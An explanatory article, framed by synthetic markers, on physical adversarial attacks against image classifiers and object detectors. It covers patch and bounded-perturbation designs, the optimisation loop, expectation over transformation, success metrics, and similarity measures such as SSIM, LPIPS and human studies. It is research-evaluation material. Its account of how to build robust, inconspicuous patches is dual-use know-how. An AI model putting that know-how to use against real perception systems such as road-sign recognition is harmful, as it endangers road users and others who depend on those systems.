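# How the Settings of Physical Adversarial Attacks Affect Success and Visual Similarity

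## What is a physical adversarial attack, and which settings does its designer choose?

A physical adversarial attack changes something in front of a camera so that an image-recognition model gives the wrong output for the image. The change may be a printed patch, a few stickers or a repainted surface. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes these as evasion attacks, which alter a trained model's input but not the model itself. The altered input, called an adversarial example, stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's output in the way the attacker wants.

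Two papers from 2017 established the forms that most later attacks take. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence without the sticker and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that could pass for graffiti. A road-sign classifier they had built mistook the sign for a Speed Limit 45 sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. The models in both papers are now outdated, but *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on face recognition, still divides the work closest to its own into patches and small gradient-based perturbations.

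### Replacing pixels or shifting them

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, which most papers scale to run from 0 to 1. Call the clean image $x$. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, write a patch attack as

$$\hat{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the attacked image, and $m$ is a mask, a grid of the same size as $x$ that holds 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\delta$ holds the patch's colours. The formula keeps the clean pixels outside the patch and replaces those inside it with the patch's colours, which need not depend on the pixels they replace. Coverage is the share of the image that the patch occupies. A patch of 84 by 84 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, the size that Dutta and Zhang mostly test, covers 14%.

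In a bounded perturbation the same letter $\delta$ stands for a change that the attacker adds to the existing pixels:

$$\hat{x} = x+\delta, \qquad |\delta_k|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every colour value } k$$

The vertical bars mean size regardless of sign, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Many papers write the same condition as $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, meaning that the largest single change may not exceed $\varepsilon$. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), researchers favour this norm because it allows the widest range of perturbations for a given $\varepsilon$.

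A patch can change colours much more than a bounded perturbation can. With a common budget of 16/255, about 0.063, a bounded perturbation can move a colour value of 0.20 to anything between roughly 0.137 and 0.263, while a patch can set it anywhere from 0 to 1.

Small changes work better in image files than on physical objects. Eykholt and colleagues explain that a camera may not register a very faint change, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and an attacker who can reach a road sign cannot alter the background behind it. Most physical attacks therefore make visible changes within a limited region.

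Many designs mix the two families. Brown and colleagues also made camouflaged patches, which must stay within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen starting picture. *PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on driving systems built around multimodal language models, uses a patch that covers about 1% of the image and also limits each pixel's change to 16/255. Eykholt and colleagues set no hard limit. They add $\delta$ to the sign under a mask, and their loss function includes a penalty for the size of the change, weighted by $\lambda$, and another for colours that a printer cannot produce. Raising $\lambda$, like lowering $\varepsilon$, is meant to keep the change small, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum. So a paper with "patch" in its title may or may not limit how much the pixels can change.

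### How the optimiser finds a pattern

Both formulas leave $\delta$ open. An optimiser has to find it, and most of the designer's settings belong to that search. The usual loop runs like this:

1. Choose a starting pattern, often random noise, sometimes a plain colour or the pixels already in the image.
2. Draw one or more training images.
3. Apply the pattern to them under random transformations, such as a rotation, a change of size or brightness, or added noise that imitates a camera's.
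4. Run the model and score its output with a loss function, a number that measures how near the attack is to its goal.
5. Change the pattern slightly in the direction that improves the score.
6. Clip the result, which means cutting any forbidden value back to the nearest allowed one.
7. Return to the second step, until the updates run out or the attack succeeds.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, put steps 3 to 6 into one line:

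$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y))\big)$$

The function $A$ puts the pattern $\delta$ on image $x$ under transformation $t$. The loss $J$ measures how far the output of the model $h_\theta$, with learned parameters $\theta$, is from the correct answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_\delta J$ shows which way to change each colour value of the pattern to increase the loss. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly the step size $\alpha$ before clipping. This pushes the model away from the correct answer without favouring any particular error. An attacker who wants a particular error replaces $y$ with a target and raises the target's probability instead, as Brown and colleagues do with "toaster".

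Lee and Kolter use different images for each update, which makes their patch universal, meaning that the same pattern can be used in any scene. Dutta and Zhang instead optimise a separate patch for each image, which is easier, but the resulting patch works less well on other images.

#### Random transformations

The random draw in step 3 is expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT after others had found that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the picture turns or shifts slightly. EOT seeks the pattern with the best average score over a distribution of viewing conditions, and estimates that average by drawing new conditions at each update. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues drew rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scales from 0.9 to 1.4, small changes of brightness,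 shifts of position, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. Over 1,000 images, with 1,000 fresh random transformations of each, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time on average. These simulated views came from the same distribution used in the optimisation, so the figure shows that EOT works for the chosen distribution, but not how well that distribution matches conditions on a street.

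The designer also chooses the ranges of the transformations. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider distribution of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation. For example, surviving rotation alone takes less change than surviving rotation, movement and rescaling together. No pattern can survive some extreme transformations, such as replacing every pixel with a random value. *AdvScene* (2026) nonetheless describes EOT as common practice for physical attacks, alongside penalties that keep a patch smooth and printable, and notes that the patch is fixed after deployment while distance, angle and surroundings keep changing.

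#### Counting the updates

An epoch is one pass over the training images. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained universal patches on 10,000 images in batches of 15, for 100 epochs in some runs. At one update per batch, that is about 667 updates per epoch and nearly 67,000 over 100 epochs. Lee and Kolter trained for 300 "steps" of 1,000 iterations each, or 300,000 updates. Dutta and Zhang, working on one image at a time, allow at most 1,000 updates before a restart and stop early once the model's confidence in the target class reaches 0.9.

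*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) uses "epochs" differently, to mean rounds of an evolutionary search on a single image. It sets the number to 200, which cannot be meaningfully compared with Pavlitskaya and colleagues' 100 epochs.

The effect of the number of updates also depends on the step size and the budget. *PhysPatch* uses 300 updates, a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255. If each update moves a colour value by a full step, the value can reach the limit of its budget in 16 updates. The remaining 284 can only adjust the changes within that budget. In a universal patch with no budget, colour values are limited only by black and white.

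### What the attacker knows

The loop above needs the model's gradient, so it assumes white-box access, which Vassilev and colleagues define as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For example, *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) optimises its patch against one ResNet50 classifier and tests it on a separately trained classifier with the same architecture.

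Without the gradient, step 5 has to change. One solution is to use the gradients of other models. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth that the optimiser had never used. Another is to try many candidates and keep the better ones. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on aircraft detection in aerial images, updates a population of candidates at each iteration, so its designer must choose a population size as well as the number of iterations. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) describes an attack that adds noise to squares of 2 by 2 pixels and counts the queries it needs. The label "black-box" covers both attacks that never query the target model and attacks that query it thousands of times (Dutta and Zhang allow 12,000 queries in their black-box test), so their success rates should not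 be ranked together.

### Scoring success

For classifiers, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the model classifies correctly without the attack, since otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes would count as the attacker's successes:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{images correct when clean and classified as } y^* \text{ when attacked}}{\text{images correct when clean}}$$

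A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class $y^*$, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The choice can change the success rate considerably. Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it a cash machine. On the same photographs, the targeted success rate was 71.4% and the untargeted rate was 100%.

Object detectors need other scores, because they return a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Pavlitskaya and colleagues keep the name ASR but use it for the average share of detected objects that disappear, compared with the number detected when a harmless white patch is in the same place. Mean average precision (mAP) is more common. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. In the version called mAP-50, the area the two boxes share must be at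 least half of the area they cover together. For one class, average precision summarises what share of the detector's boxes are correct and what share of the true objects it finds as the required confidence varies. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes, and a strong attack leaves it low.

mAP depends on settings that have nothing to do with the attack. With no patch at all, Lee and Kolter's detector scored 55.4% when they kept every box with a confidence above 0.001, and 40.9% when they kept only those above 0.5. Their patch brought these figures down to 13.8% and 7.2%. An author who compared an unattacked score at the first threshold with an attacked score at the second would overstate the damage. The reference labels matter too: *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) takes the detector's own predictions on clean images as the truth,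 so its clean score is 100% by construction.

### Two words with several meanings

"Clip" and "noise" appear in most papers on these attacks, and each can refer to several settings. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 only ensures that a pattern is a valid image. Clipping to a budget limits how far the pattern may depart from the clean image. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes this second operation as projection, in which the algorithm moves the perturbation back to the limit whenever an update carries it past $\varepsilon$. Some designs don't need to clip the colour range. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020), for example, passes the pattern through a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

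Noise can be part of the search's starting point, a condition under which the pattern must still work, or the means of attack. For example, the bounded attack in the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) starts its search from the clean image plus a small random offset.

| Word | What the setting does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | Keeps every colour value between 0 and 1 | Lee and Kolter, after each update |
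| Clip | Keeps every change within the budget $\varepsilon$ | *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* |
| Clip | Keeps candidates in an evolutionary search within range | *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* |
| Noise | Supplies the starting pattern of a patch | Pavlitskaya and colleagues, normal distribution N(0.5, 0.5) |
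| Noise | Offsets the start of a bounded attack | *Torchattacks*, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ |
| Noise | Imitates the camera during EOT | Athalye and colleagues, standard deviation 0 to 0.1 |
| Noise | Changes the pixels as the attack itself | *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, variance 0.0005 to 0.01 |

The top values in the last two rows are also easy to misread because one is a standard deviation and the other is a variance. A standard deviation of 0.1 is a variance of 0.01, so the two values describe the same spread if both papers scale pixels from 0 to 1.

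### Freedom against resemblance

Designers generally expect more effective attacks to be more noticeable. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which studies traffic signs, describes this trade-off as inherent to patch attacks, and *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) observed it in universal patches designed to look natural. The argument for this expectation is that every pattern allowed under a tight limit on appearance is also allowed under a looser one, so loosening the limit cannot weaken the best possible attack. But an optimiser may not find the best pattern, and the strongest pattern need not use all the freedom the limit allows.

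Dutta and Zhang compared methods using patches of equal size and "toaster" as the target, and found that restricting the patch lowered its success by an amount that depended on the classifier. Against a recent classifier, Swin Transformer Base, Brown and colleagues' unrestricted method succeeded on 97.9% of images and a method with a budget of 16/255 on 70.5%. Against the older ResNet-50, the same restriction lowered success only from 99.1% to 97.8%. On both classifiers, the restricted patch looked far more like the pixels it covered, with a structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) of about 0.8 within the patch area, compared with 0.01 or less for the unrestricted patch. Dutta and Zhang's own method did better than the restricted one on both measures, with success above 99% and similarity of at least 0.94 on the two models. It has no fixed budget, but searches for textured places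 where people notice changes less and penalises visible changes.

The method's inventors ran these tests digitally, so the results do not show that the exception holds after printing. They do show that how much success an attack loses by maintaining visual similarity depends on the model and on how the designer uses the allowed changes. The rule therefore has to be checked separately for each setting: the number of updates, the clipping limit, the noise, and the size and position of the pattern.

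## How is similarity to the clean image measured, and does it match what people see?

To measure how a setting affects an attack's appearance, researchers need a score for how much the attacked image differs from the clean one. Several such scores exist, and they can give very different results for the same change.

### Pixel differences

The simplest scores subtract one image from the other. For a clean image $x$ and an attacked image $\hat{x}$ with $n$ colour values each, the two usual ones are

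$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty=\max_k|\hat{x}_k-x_k|, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\hat{x}_k-x_k)^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest single change, which a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as lists of $n$ numbers. It grows when the changes get larger or when more pixels change. Some papers divide the sum of squared changes by $n$ before taking the square root, which gives the root mean square error (RMSE).

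Neither norm accounts for what surrounds a pixel. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, point out that closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. For example, shifting a photograph of foliage sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, though nobody would notice the shift. A faint regular pattern across a clear sky can be obvious even when the L2 distance is small.

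### Structure: SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) dates from 2004 and works on small windows of the image. As Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, explain, it scores each window of one image against the same window of the other and then averages the scores over the whole image. For windows $p$ and $q$, the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q)=\frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q+C_1)(2\sigma_{pq}+C_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+C_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+C_2)}$$

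Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The covariance $\sigma_{pq}$ is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, keep the fraction stable when a window is almost black or almost uniform. The first bracket in each line compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. The score is 1 for identical windows and about 0 for unrelated ones.

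It helps to put some numbers through these formulas. The table does so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.7 | above 0.99 |
| Every value of a plain mid-grey image rises by 16/255 | 0.063 | 24 | 0.99 |
| Every value of a plain mid-grey image goes up or down by 16/255 at random | 0.063 | 24 | about 0.2 |
| The same random change on a strong texture (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.063 | 24 | about 0.95 |

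The last three rows have the same values under both norms but different SSIM scores. Random speckle greatly lowers the SSIM of a plain surface, which has no structure of its own, but barely lowers that of a rough one. People also find speckle harder to see on gravel than on a painted wall, so SSIM matches what they see better than the norms do here. However, an attacker can also raise SSIM just by moving the pattern to a busier part of the picture.

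### Learned features: LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what a neural network computes from the two images. (The "patch" in the name is any small piece of an image and has nothing to do with adversarial patches.) Both images go through a network trained to classify pictures, often AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. At each layer $j$ and each position $u$, the network produces a list of feature values, $o^j_u$, which LPIPS rescales to a common length. In the form that Ghazanfari and colleagues give, with the positions renamed, the distance is

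$$d(x,\hat{x})=\sum_j\frac{1}{W_jH_j}\sum_{u}\big\|w_j\odot\big(o^j_u(x)-o^j_u(\hat{x})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Dividing the inner sum by $W_jH_j$, the number of positions in the layer, gives an average. The weights $w_j$ set how much each feature counts and were fitted to a large collection of human judgements. An LPIPS of 0 means the network's features are the same for both images.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a simpler version that omits the fitted weights and takes the square root of the total. If all the weights in the formula above equal 1, a distance of 0.25 becomes 0.5 in this version. An LPIPS score therefore means little without the version and network used to compute it.

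### Colour: ΔE

None of the scores so far is designed to measure how different two colours look. That is the job of ΔE, which first converts each colour to the CIELAB system: $L^*$ for lightness, $a^*$ for the range from green to red, and $b^*$ for the range from blue to yellow. The oldest version is the straight-line distance between the two colours,

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2+(\Delta a^*)^2+(\Delta b^*)^2}$$

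and later versions correct it where it departs from human judgement. A ΔE of about 2 is a common rule of thumb for the smallest difference that people notice between two flat colours side by side.

Two changes to a mid-grey pixel, with all three channels at 0.5 in the usual sRGB encoding, can have the same L∞ norm of 0.063 but different ΔE values. Raising all three channels by 16/255 makes a lighter grey, with a ΔE of about 6. Raising red by 16/255 and lowering green by the same amount turns the pixel pinkish, with a ΔE of about 16. ΔE suits printed patterns because an instrument can measure the colour of a print directly, but it compares one point with another and does not measure texture.

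### Two scores that answer other questions

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of neural-network features in two sets of images. It can measure how closely a set of generated patches resembles real pictures as a group, but not how closely an attacked image resembles its clean version. CLIP scores compare two images, or an image and a caption, using a model trained on captioned pictures. They mostly reflect whether the subject is the same.

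That difference can change which attack ranks higher. Dutta and Zhang compared their own attack on the classifier VGG16 with a masked version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the bounded attack with a budget of 16/255, and scored both within the patch area. Their patch had a higher SSIM (0.90 against 0.81) but a slightly lower CLIP score (72.7 against 73.9).

### The whole image or only the patch

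SSIM is an average over positions, so a small patch can hide in it. Suppose that a patch covers a share $c$ of the image and everything else stays as it was. Windows outside the patch score 1, and windows inside it average the local SSIM. The global score is then roughly

$$\mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{global}}\approx(1-c)\cdot 1+c\cdot\mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{local}}=1-c\,(1-\mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{local}})$$

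A patch that covers 14% of the image and has a local SSIM of 0.01 shares almost nothing with the pixels it replaced, yet the global SSIM is $1-0.14\times0.99$, or about 0.86.

Dutta and Zhang report both local and global SSIM, which allows a test of the rule. Their circular patch is 84 pixels across, covers 11% of the image and has a local SSIM of 0.95. The rule gives a global SSIM of 0.9945, and they report 0.99. This is an easy test because almost any patch so close to the original would pass. The unrestricted patch of Brown and colleagues on Swin Transformer Base is a harder test, with a local SSIM of 0.003. The rule gives a global SSIM of 0.86, and the reported value is 0.83.

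The gap probably arises because SSIM windows centered just outside the patch still include part of it. Windows are usually 11 by 11 pixels, so this happens up to five pixels from the patch's edge. The affected area could then be as large as 94 by 94 pixels, or 17.6% of the image, and if every window centered there scored close to zero, the global SSIM would be 0.82. Overlap doesn't explain everything, though. The masked PGD patch on the same classifier has a local score of 0.80 and a global score of 0.94, while the rule gives 0.97. Across all of Dutta and Zhang's ImageNet comparisons, the rule stays within about 0.04 of the reported score, so it can help identify misleading scores but can't replace a measurement.

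Dilution gets worse as patches get smaller. At a coverage of 1%, like that of *PhysPatch*, a patch with no resemblance at all to what it covers still leaves a global SSIM of about 0.99. A patch covering 14% needs a local SSIM of about 0.93 to earn the same score. A reader who knows the coverage can turn the rule round,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{local}}\approx 1-\frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{global}}}{c}$$

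but for small patches this soon breaks down. When $c$ is 0.01, rounding the global score to two decimals is enough to shift the local estimate by half a point either way.

Among the other measures, unchanged pixels don't dilute L∞, which keeps only the largest change, or L2, which adds up the changes without averaging. They do dilute RMSE and, less predictably, LPIPS. The circular patch has a local LPIPS of 0.085 and a global LPIPS of 0.016, whereas scaling the local value by the patch's share of the image would give 0.009. LPIPS compares network features, and each feature depends on a wide area of the image, so the patch also disturbs features outside its borders.

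Local scores also have a weakness. They are computed on the patch area alone, so they leave out how the patch fits into its surroundings and any outline around it, both of which people see when they look at the picture. Reporting the local score, the global score and the coverage together addresses most of these cases.

### What people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether these scores match human sight on adversarial images. They showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a photograph and an attacked copy of it for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. People then said whether the two images were the same or different. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a check, it also included pairs of identical images, and people called only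 4.1% of these different.

For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average distance between the two images in a pair with the share of pairs that people called different. LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the human answers. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network correlated better with them than L2 did.

The 0.94 correlation compares averages for whole groups of images. Averaging removes the variation between individual images, so the correlation across them may well be lower. The seven attacks were small pixel changes, compression artefacts, slight geometric distortions, recolourings and two attacks that limit LPIPS itself, so none was a patch. Laidlaw and colleagues explicitly exclude patches from the kind of attack they study, since a patch may be plain to see.

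Results for single images look more modest. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used a dataset in which people saw a reference image and two distorted versions, then picked the version closer to the reference. Over all 36,344 cases, AlexNet-based LPIPS scored 69.8% for agreement with people's choices, SSIM 63.1% and L2 63.2%. Guessing would score 50%, and no measure could reach 100% because people often disagreed with one another. On the 12,227 cases where everyone made the same choice, LPIPS scored 92.4%, SSIM 80.8% and L2 79.7%. The distortions included blur, compression and flaws from image-enhancement software, but not attacks on a classifier. Still, the results suggest that LPIPS is the better guide to which of two changes looks smaller, and that SSIM is hardly better than L2.

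#### The invisible patch

For patches, the most direct evidence comes from Dutta and Zhang's own study of their method, IAP (invisible adversarial patch). IAP places the patch where the image has enough texture to hide a change and where the pixels strongly affect the classifier's decision. It starts from the image's own pixels, and each update shifts a pixel's three colour channels together, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour.

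IAP's penalty for visible changes is another similarity measure, a weighted average of the pixel changes within the patch:

$$D(x,\hat{x})=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-\hat{x}_k|}{\sigma_k+\lambda}$$

The patch is $h$ by $w$ pixels, $\sigma_k$ reflects how much the clean image varies around pixel $k$, and $\lambda$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. To compute $\sigma_k$, Dutta and Zhang measure the variation along the horizontal and vertical axes and use the smaller of the two, so that a straight edge isn't counted as texture. A change on a flat surface is therefore penalized far more than the same change on a textured one. SSIM is also less sensitive to changes in texture, as the table above showed, so IAP's high SSIM is partly a result of its design. For this reason, a test with people is more informative than another similarity score.

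Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people 20 pairs of images each. Every pair had a clean image and an adversarial one, made with IAP in ten pairs and with masked PGD in the other ten. People could answer that the left image was adversarial, that the right one was, that both looked clean, or that both looked adversarial. They correctly picked out 4.2% of the IAP images (about 12 of 280 answers) and 94.5% of the masked PGD images (about 265 of 280).

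Masked PGD patches are the more visible attack, yet they score high on similarity on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a local SSIM of about 0.8 and a global SSIM of about 0.94. On face images their local SSIM is lower, from 0.61 to 0.65. Dutta and Zhang don't say which collection the pairs came from, so the 94.5% can't be matched to an exact score, but a global SSIM above 0.9 is not evidence that people will miss a patch.

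The difference between the two attacks is too large to be due to chance. It is less certain how well the 4.2% applies to other viewers and images. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning and 82% knew about adversarial examples, which probably made them better than average at spotting the attacks. They also saw the clean image beside the attacked one and knew what to look for. A driver passing a sign has neither advantage, so in these respects the attack was easier to spot in the test than it would be on the road.

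The test was lenient in another respect, because people with a faint suspicion could still answer "both look clean". If they had been forced to choose the left or the right image, guessing would have given 50%, and any score clearly above that would have shown that they saw something. The 4.2% therefore measures how often people were confident enough to correctly pick out the altered image, and doesn't show that the patches were invisible. Each person saw only ten images per attack, and all were digital, so the study can't show how noticeable a printed IAP patch would be.

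### Looking natural is a different goal

Similarity to the clean image matters most when somebody has the clean image to compare with, and nobody in the street does. A sticker that resembles graffiti can differ from the bare sign in every pixel it covers and still raise no suspicion, because people are used to graffiti on signs. A flaw can also be visible but barely change the measured similarity. Dutta and Zhang list as a limitation of IAP that single pixels may become unnaturally bright or dark next to their neighbours, and a few such pixels would hardly change an average over the whole image.

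Authors claim naturalness much more often than they test it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, and 20 of these described their attack as natural or stealthy. The share rose from 7 of the 22 papers before 2020 to 13 of the 26 from 2020 on. According to the list published with the survey, five of the 20 papers tested the claim on people and one used SSIM and a colour distance. The list shows no test for the other 14, which include Eykholt and colleagues' paper on road-sign stickers, although the survey's main text gives the number as 11.

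The five human tests also used different questions. In one, people sorted images into "natural and realistic" or not, in another they gave scores from 1 to 10, and in a third they ranked patches. In a fourth, they only had to say whether they still recognised the object, so a very odd-looking object could pass.

Li and colleagues then compared five published attacks in a single test. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to render a car with each attack, with harmless paintwork and with no pattern. They varied the background, light, viewing angle and distance, which gave 2,688 images. The 126 participants, recruited on a campus, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds, without a clean version beside it, and rated it from 1 to 5. Clean cars averaged 3.93, and the highest-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. The instructions asked whether the picture looked "natural and beautiful", so taste may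 account for some of that difference.

The similarity scores predicted these ratings poorly. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if a score put all the images in the same order as people did, was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 504 photographs of a toy car carrying printed patterns, and found correlations of 0.36 for SSIM and −0.27 for LPIPS. LPIPS measures distance, so a useful score would normally have a strongly negative correlation with the ratings. The LPIPS correlation was weak in both tests, and Li and colleagues don't explain why its sign differs between them. They advise against using either score to measure naturalness for physical attacks.

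The raters didn't agree with each other very well, which may be part of why SSIM and LPIPS matched their ratings poorly. Even after Li and colleagues removed careless answers, the consistency of the ratings was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. But a predictor trained on the ratings reached a correlation of 0.75 on the simulated images, so the ratings contained a good deal of information that SSIM and LPIPS missed.

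These results are compatible with the 0.94 reported by Laidlaw and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. Participants in Laidlaw's study said whether two images differed, and the attacks were mostly faint, whereas those in Li's study said whether a heavily patterned car looked right. An evaluator has to decide which question matters for the attack before choosing a score.

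Naturalness also depends on viewing conditions. The same attacks looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. The choice of conditions could raise ratings by up to 34.7% and reverse a ranking. Overall, UPC, an attack that hides its pattern in a picture of a bird, was rated more natural than another attack, AdvCam, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some angles. An author who photographs two attacks from one favourable angle can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Li and colleagues suggest a short standard test with ten images per attack, covering five horizontal and two vertical angles.

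Their work also offers evidence on whether an attack has to be less successful to look more natural. They added their predictor to the loss function of DAS, another attack on cars, so that the pattern was optimised for naturalness as well as for errors. Eleven new raters scored the best result 18.9% higher than the original DAS pattern, and its attack strength was 2.7% higher. The evidence is thin, since it comes from eleven people and one attack, but like IAP it suggests that some published attacks look worse than they need to.

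### Scores can be fooled too

LPIPS relies on a neural network, the kind of model these attacks exploit. Ghildyal and Liu took pairs of distorted images for which a similarity score and people ranked the same image as closer to the reference, then slightly altered that image to reverse the score's ranking. Their PGD attack, which could change each colour value by at most about 4/255, reversed the ranking in 78% of cases for AlexNet-based LPIPS, 54% for SSIM and only 24% for L2, the crudest of the three. Changing a single pixel reversed the LPIPS ranking in 82% of cases, but the images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel made up a larger share of the image than it would in a typical photograph.

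Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked LPIPS itself, searching for changes of at most 0.05 per colour value that would maximise it. Nearly all of their test images ended up with an LPIPS above 0.5. Drawing on Laidlaw and colleagues' work, they take changes at that level to be visible to people, but they describe the changes in their own images as nearly imperceptible.

In both studies the score exaggerates a difference that people can barely see. The reverse, where an obvious change scores as a small one, is more worrying when evaluating an attack. It can happen when the attack's loss function includes the same score that is later reported, because the optimiser will exploit any gap between the score and human perception. A second score helps, but not always. When Ghildyal and Liu altered images to fool AlexNet-based LPIPS and tested them on other measures, the strongest version reversed SSIM's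 judgement in 26% of cases and that of VGG-based LPIPS in 43%. So the best check on an attack optimised with one form of LPIPS is probably a different kind of score, or human judgement.

Some researchers have tried to fix this problem. Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained LPIPS on attacked images, and the result, R-LPIPS, gave small distances for the changes that the original had scored wrongly. Salamati and colleagues had a person judge similarity instead of a formula. Their search produces up to 20 candidate images at a time, and the person picks those that look most like the original image. About ten rounds of questions were enough to find a misclassified image. But they used small images, such as handwritten digits and cropped traffic signs, and it isn't clear that people would be willing to do this for a universal patch that takes tens of thousands of updates.

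### A photographed scene has no exact clean copy

All the formulas above except FID and the captioned form of CLIP need a clean image for comparison, and the pixel norms and SSIM also need the two images to line up pixel by pixel. Digital attacks meet both requirements because the attacker has the original file. For a photograph of a printed patch, the closest substitute is another photograph of the same place without the patch, taken at a different moment. The camera may have shifted by a fraction of a pixel, a cloud may have passed, and the sensor adds fresh noise to every exposure. The score then includes these differences as well as those caused by the patch. Li and colleagues gave this as their reason for assessing naturalness without a reference image.

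One partial remedy is to fix the camera and take two clean photographs as well as the attacked one. If the SSIM between the two clean ones is 0.93, you can learn very little about the patch from a score of 0.92 for the attacked photograph. Another partial remedy is to measure ΔE on the object, comparing the print with the surface it covers. Neither replaces human ratings, and automatic substitutes for those ratings aren't yet reliable outside the laboratory. The predictor that reached a correlation of 0.75 on simulated cars reached only 0.43 on photographs of the toy car.

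Most similarity scores describe the digital image before printing, and the scored image isn't always the one that gets printed. When Dutta and Zhang tested IAP on real objects, they started the optimisation from a picture of a sticker instead of the object's own pixels, so the high local SSIM from their digital tests doesn't apply to the stickers they printed.

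## What do more training epochs change?

More training usually makes an attack succeed more often on the images and model used to optimise it, but the gains shrink as training goes on. If nothing limits the changes, the pattern can also drift further from the clean image. A paper's epoch count isn't enough to tell how far either process has gone, because the amount of work in an epoch varies widely between papers.

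### Converting epochs to updates

For a gradient-based attack trained on a set of images, the number of updates $U$ is

$$U=E\times\lceil N/B\rceil$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs, $N$ is the number of training images and $B$ is the batch size, meaning how many images the optimiser uses for each update. The brackets round up to a whole number. This is how the 100 epochs of Pavlitskaya and colleagues, with batches of 15, come to about 66,700 updates. Batches of 5 would triple that number without changing the number of epochs, although each update would rest on fewer images and follow a noisier gradient.

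Lee and Kolter's 300 "steps" included four and a half times as many updates as those 100 epochs, so the threefold difference between the two numbers understates how much longer they trained.

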